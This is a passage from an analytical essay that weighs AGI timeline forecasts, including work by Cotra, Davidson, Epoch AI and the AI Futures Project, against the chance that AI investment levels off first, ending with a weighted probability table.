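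Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her spending forecast has held up well so far. It implies $1.4 billion for the largest training run in 2026, and one scenario published that year put the cost at about $1.5 billion. Her forecast was weaker on progress in training methods. She assumed the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but 80,000 Hours reports that it has fallen tenfold every two years.

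Cotra projected that the cost of the largest training run would reach 1% of US GDP in the early 2040s. Her 2020 median date for transformative AI was later than that, so her assumptions made levelling off more likely to come first, but her 2022 median was slightly earlier. The 1% cap applies to a single training run, though, and final runs are a minority of research spending, so a lab's whole research budget would reach any given share of the economy sooner.

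In Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also for Open Philanthropy, spending depends on what AI can do. Investment grows steadily until AI is useful enough for investors to notice, which Davidson calls "wake up". It then grows much faster until it approaches limits on chips and on the share of the economy that can go to AI. AI also does a growing part of the research. His median estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

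Investment jumped after ChatGPT and growth in the supply of AI chips has since slowed, which fits the first part of the model. The three-year estimate remains untested because nobody has measured the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do. If the estimate is right and AI passed 20% by the end of 2026, AGI would arrive around 2029, and there would be only about a year before then in which spending could finish levelling off.

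GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, calculates how much an economy should invest in computing power, assuming automation's effect on future output is known in advance. It puts the best investment at $25 trillion immediately, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. Actual AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year.

Epoch AI attributes the gap to the caution of real investors, who expand in steps. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. GATE also accounts for little of the time that construction takes. It is therefore useful for showing how valuable AGI could be, but of little use for studying a shortage of funds, because the model's investors know they will get their money back.

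The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model that takes the growth of computing power mainly as an input and forecasts when AI will be an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 that quarter.

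In one method from the group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the labs work twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. An automated coder would need a speed-up of about 20, so the gain must rise from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If the true speed-up were only 1.04, his lower bound, it would take about 45 months and arrive in 2030.

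The full model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and one author lowers that to 60% to allow for errors in the model. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. An automated coder would fall short of AGI, since much cognitive work isn't programming. 80,000 Hours reports that the group expects AI that beats top experts at almost all cognitive tasks to follow one to three years later.

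### Whether a burst bubble would delay AGI

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* considers whether money could run out before AGI. Its projections suggest that capital is more likely than staff to be the obstacle. OpenAI's workforce was doubling every year and would reach about 210,000 in 2030, roughly the size of Microsoft's. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have received about $23 trillion, more than the $14.3 trillion in all the world's sovereign wealth funds. Heninger and Kidd thought it plausible that the labs would hit serious economic limits before 2033, the Metaculus date for AGI, but did not predict whether progress would then slow or stop.

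A comment on the essay pointed out that OpenAI seemed to be planning a plateau. Projections reported in September 2025 showed its research compute costs growing less than linearly, and the commenter expected the levelling off to be obvious within two or three years. OpenAI soon abandoned that plan, aimed to triple its total compute spending in 2026, and raised its 2027 revenue forecast from about $60 billion to $105 billion. A plateau in a company's plans is therefore weak evidence about its spending more than a year ahead.

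Those who expect larger training runs to produce AGI think a crash would delay it, since labs would lose the money for the next models. Others reply that investors can panic over things unrelated to AI, such as advertising sales or export controls, and that a fall in share prices then isn't evidence of how close AGI is. Both can be right, because a crash caused by weak advertising sales would still leave less money for research. A crash caused by disappointing models would also be evidence that AGI was further away.

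Some researchers doubt that the money matters much. François Chollet, a prominent critic of the idea that scaling leads to AGI, argues that language models have drawn people and funding away from other approaches. If he is right, a crash might help by freeing researchers to try them. But it would also reduce funding for those approaches, and most of the 2026 progress came from the methods that Chollet doubts.

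Progress would probably continue for some time after a crash. A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* offers a low-confidence guess that if the labs stopped adding compute and staff, the pace of improvement in their methods would take two or three years to halve. Researchers would still have the existing chips, and chips would get cheaper to rent if weaker labs failed. If spending crashed in 2028, AGI could therefore still be possible around 2030, only a year or two after spending levelled off.

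### Whose forecasts deserve weight

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checks 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

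The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions with $1 million rewards. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 23% on a hard programming test by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier.

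Forecasts for shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median respondent expected the best score on the FrontierMath test at the end of 2025 to be 40%, and it was 40.7%. The median forecast for a test of hacking skills, however, was 20 percentage points too low. People seem able to extend a trend for a year but hesitate to extend it for several.

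This record suggests giving less weight to the surveys with dates in 2081 and 2116 and more to people close to the labs. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the companies' usual error, a factor of one to three, gives a date between late 2028 and 2035. The AI Futures Project found that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, a good result for such an aggressive forecast.

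But the record mostly covers tests and revenue, so it is weaker evidence about AGI. Forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now were right. Repeated forecasts that AGI is near can also stay wrong for a long time. According to the comment that cites the surveys, Dario Amodei put something like AGI two to three years away in 2023 and gave the same estimate about 20 months later.

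Revenue also matters because it pays for research. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd expected $225 billion for frontier AI by the end of the year, which now looks far too high because OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn. AI capabilities have advanced faster than most forecasters expected, though not faster than company leaders did, while revenue has fallen between the cautious and bold forecasts. This is a stronger reason to raise the estimated rate of AGI than to lower the estimated rate of levelling off.

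### A range

The estimate below uses three speeds of progress, so that the timing of AGI and the timing of levelling off are linked. It starts in January 2027, and spending cannot finish levelling off before the end of 2028. The yearly rates are judgements.

| | Fast progress | Middling progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI rate, 2027–2032 | 35% | 12% | 3% |
| AGI rate, from 2033 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
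| Levelling-off rate, 2029–2032 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Levelling-off rate, from 2033 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that levelling off comes first | 8% | 46% | 85% |
| Weight | 45% | 35% | 20% |

The weighted average is about 37%. With these weights, the chance of AGI is 42% by the end of 2029 and 67% by the end of 2035, before counting any delay from weaker spending. These are close to the 40% and 70% that Todd gives for transformative AI. Fast progress gets the largest weight because forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress for 18 months. Slow progress still gets a fifth of the weight because AI remains unreliable on long and poorly defined work, which makes up much of what people are paid to do.

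The estimate depends more on the weights than on the levelling-off rates. Halving every levelling-off rate lowers it to 31%, and doubling them raises it to 43%. Changing the weights to 60%, 30% and 10% gives 27%, and changing them to 25%, 35% and 40% gives 52%. A reasonable range is about 25% to 50%. Allowing for a 5% chance of a ban on advanced AI before 2030 would add at most three percentage points to the chance of levelling off first.

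The estimate can fall outside that range under other definitions of AGI. For minimal AGI, it is about 19% if Legg's latest forecast and the 37% estimate get equal weight. For full AGI, it rises to about 56% if we assume a gap of four and a half years after AGI as defined here, which is the middle of Legg's three-to-six-year interval. That is probably a little high, because Legg's interval starts from minimal AGI, which is easier to reach than AGI as defined here.
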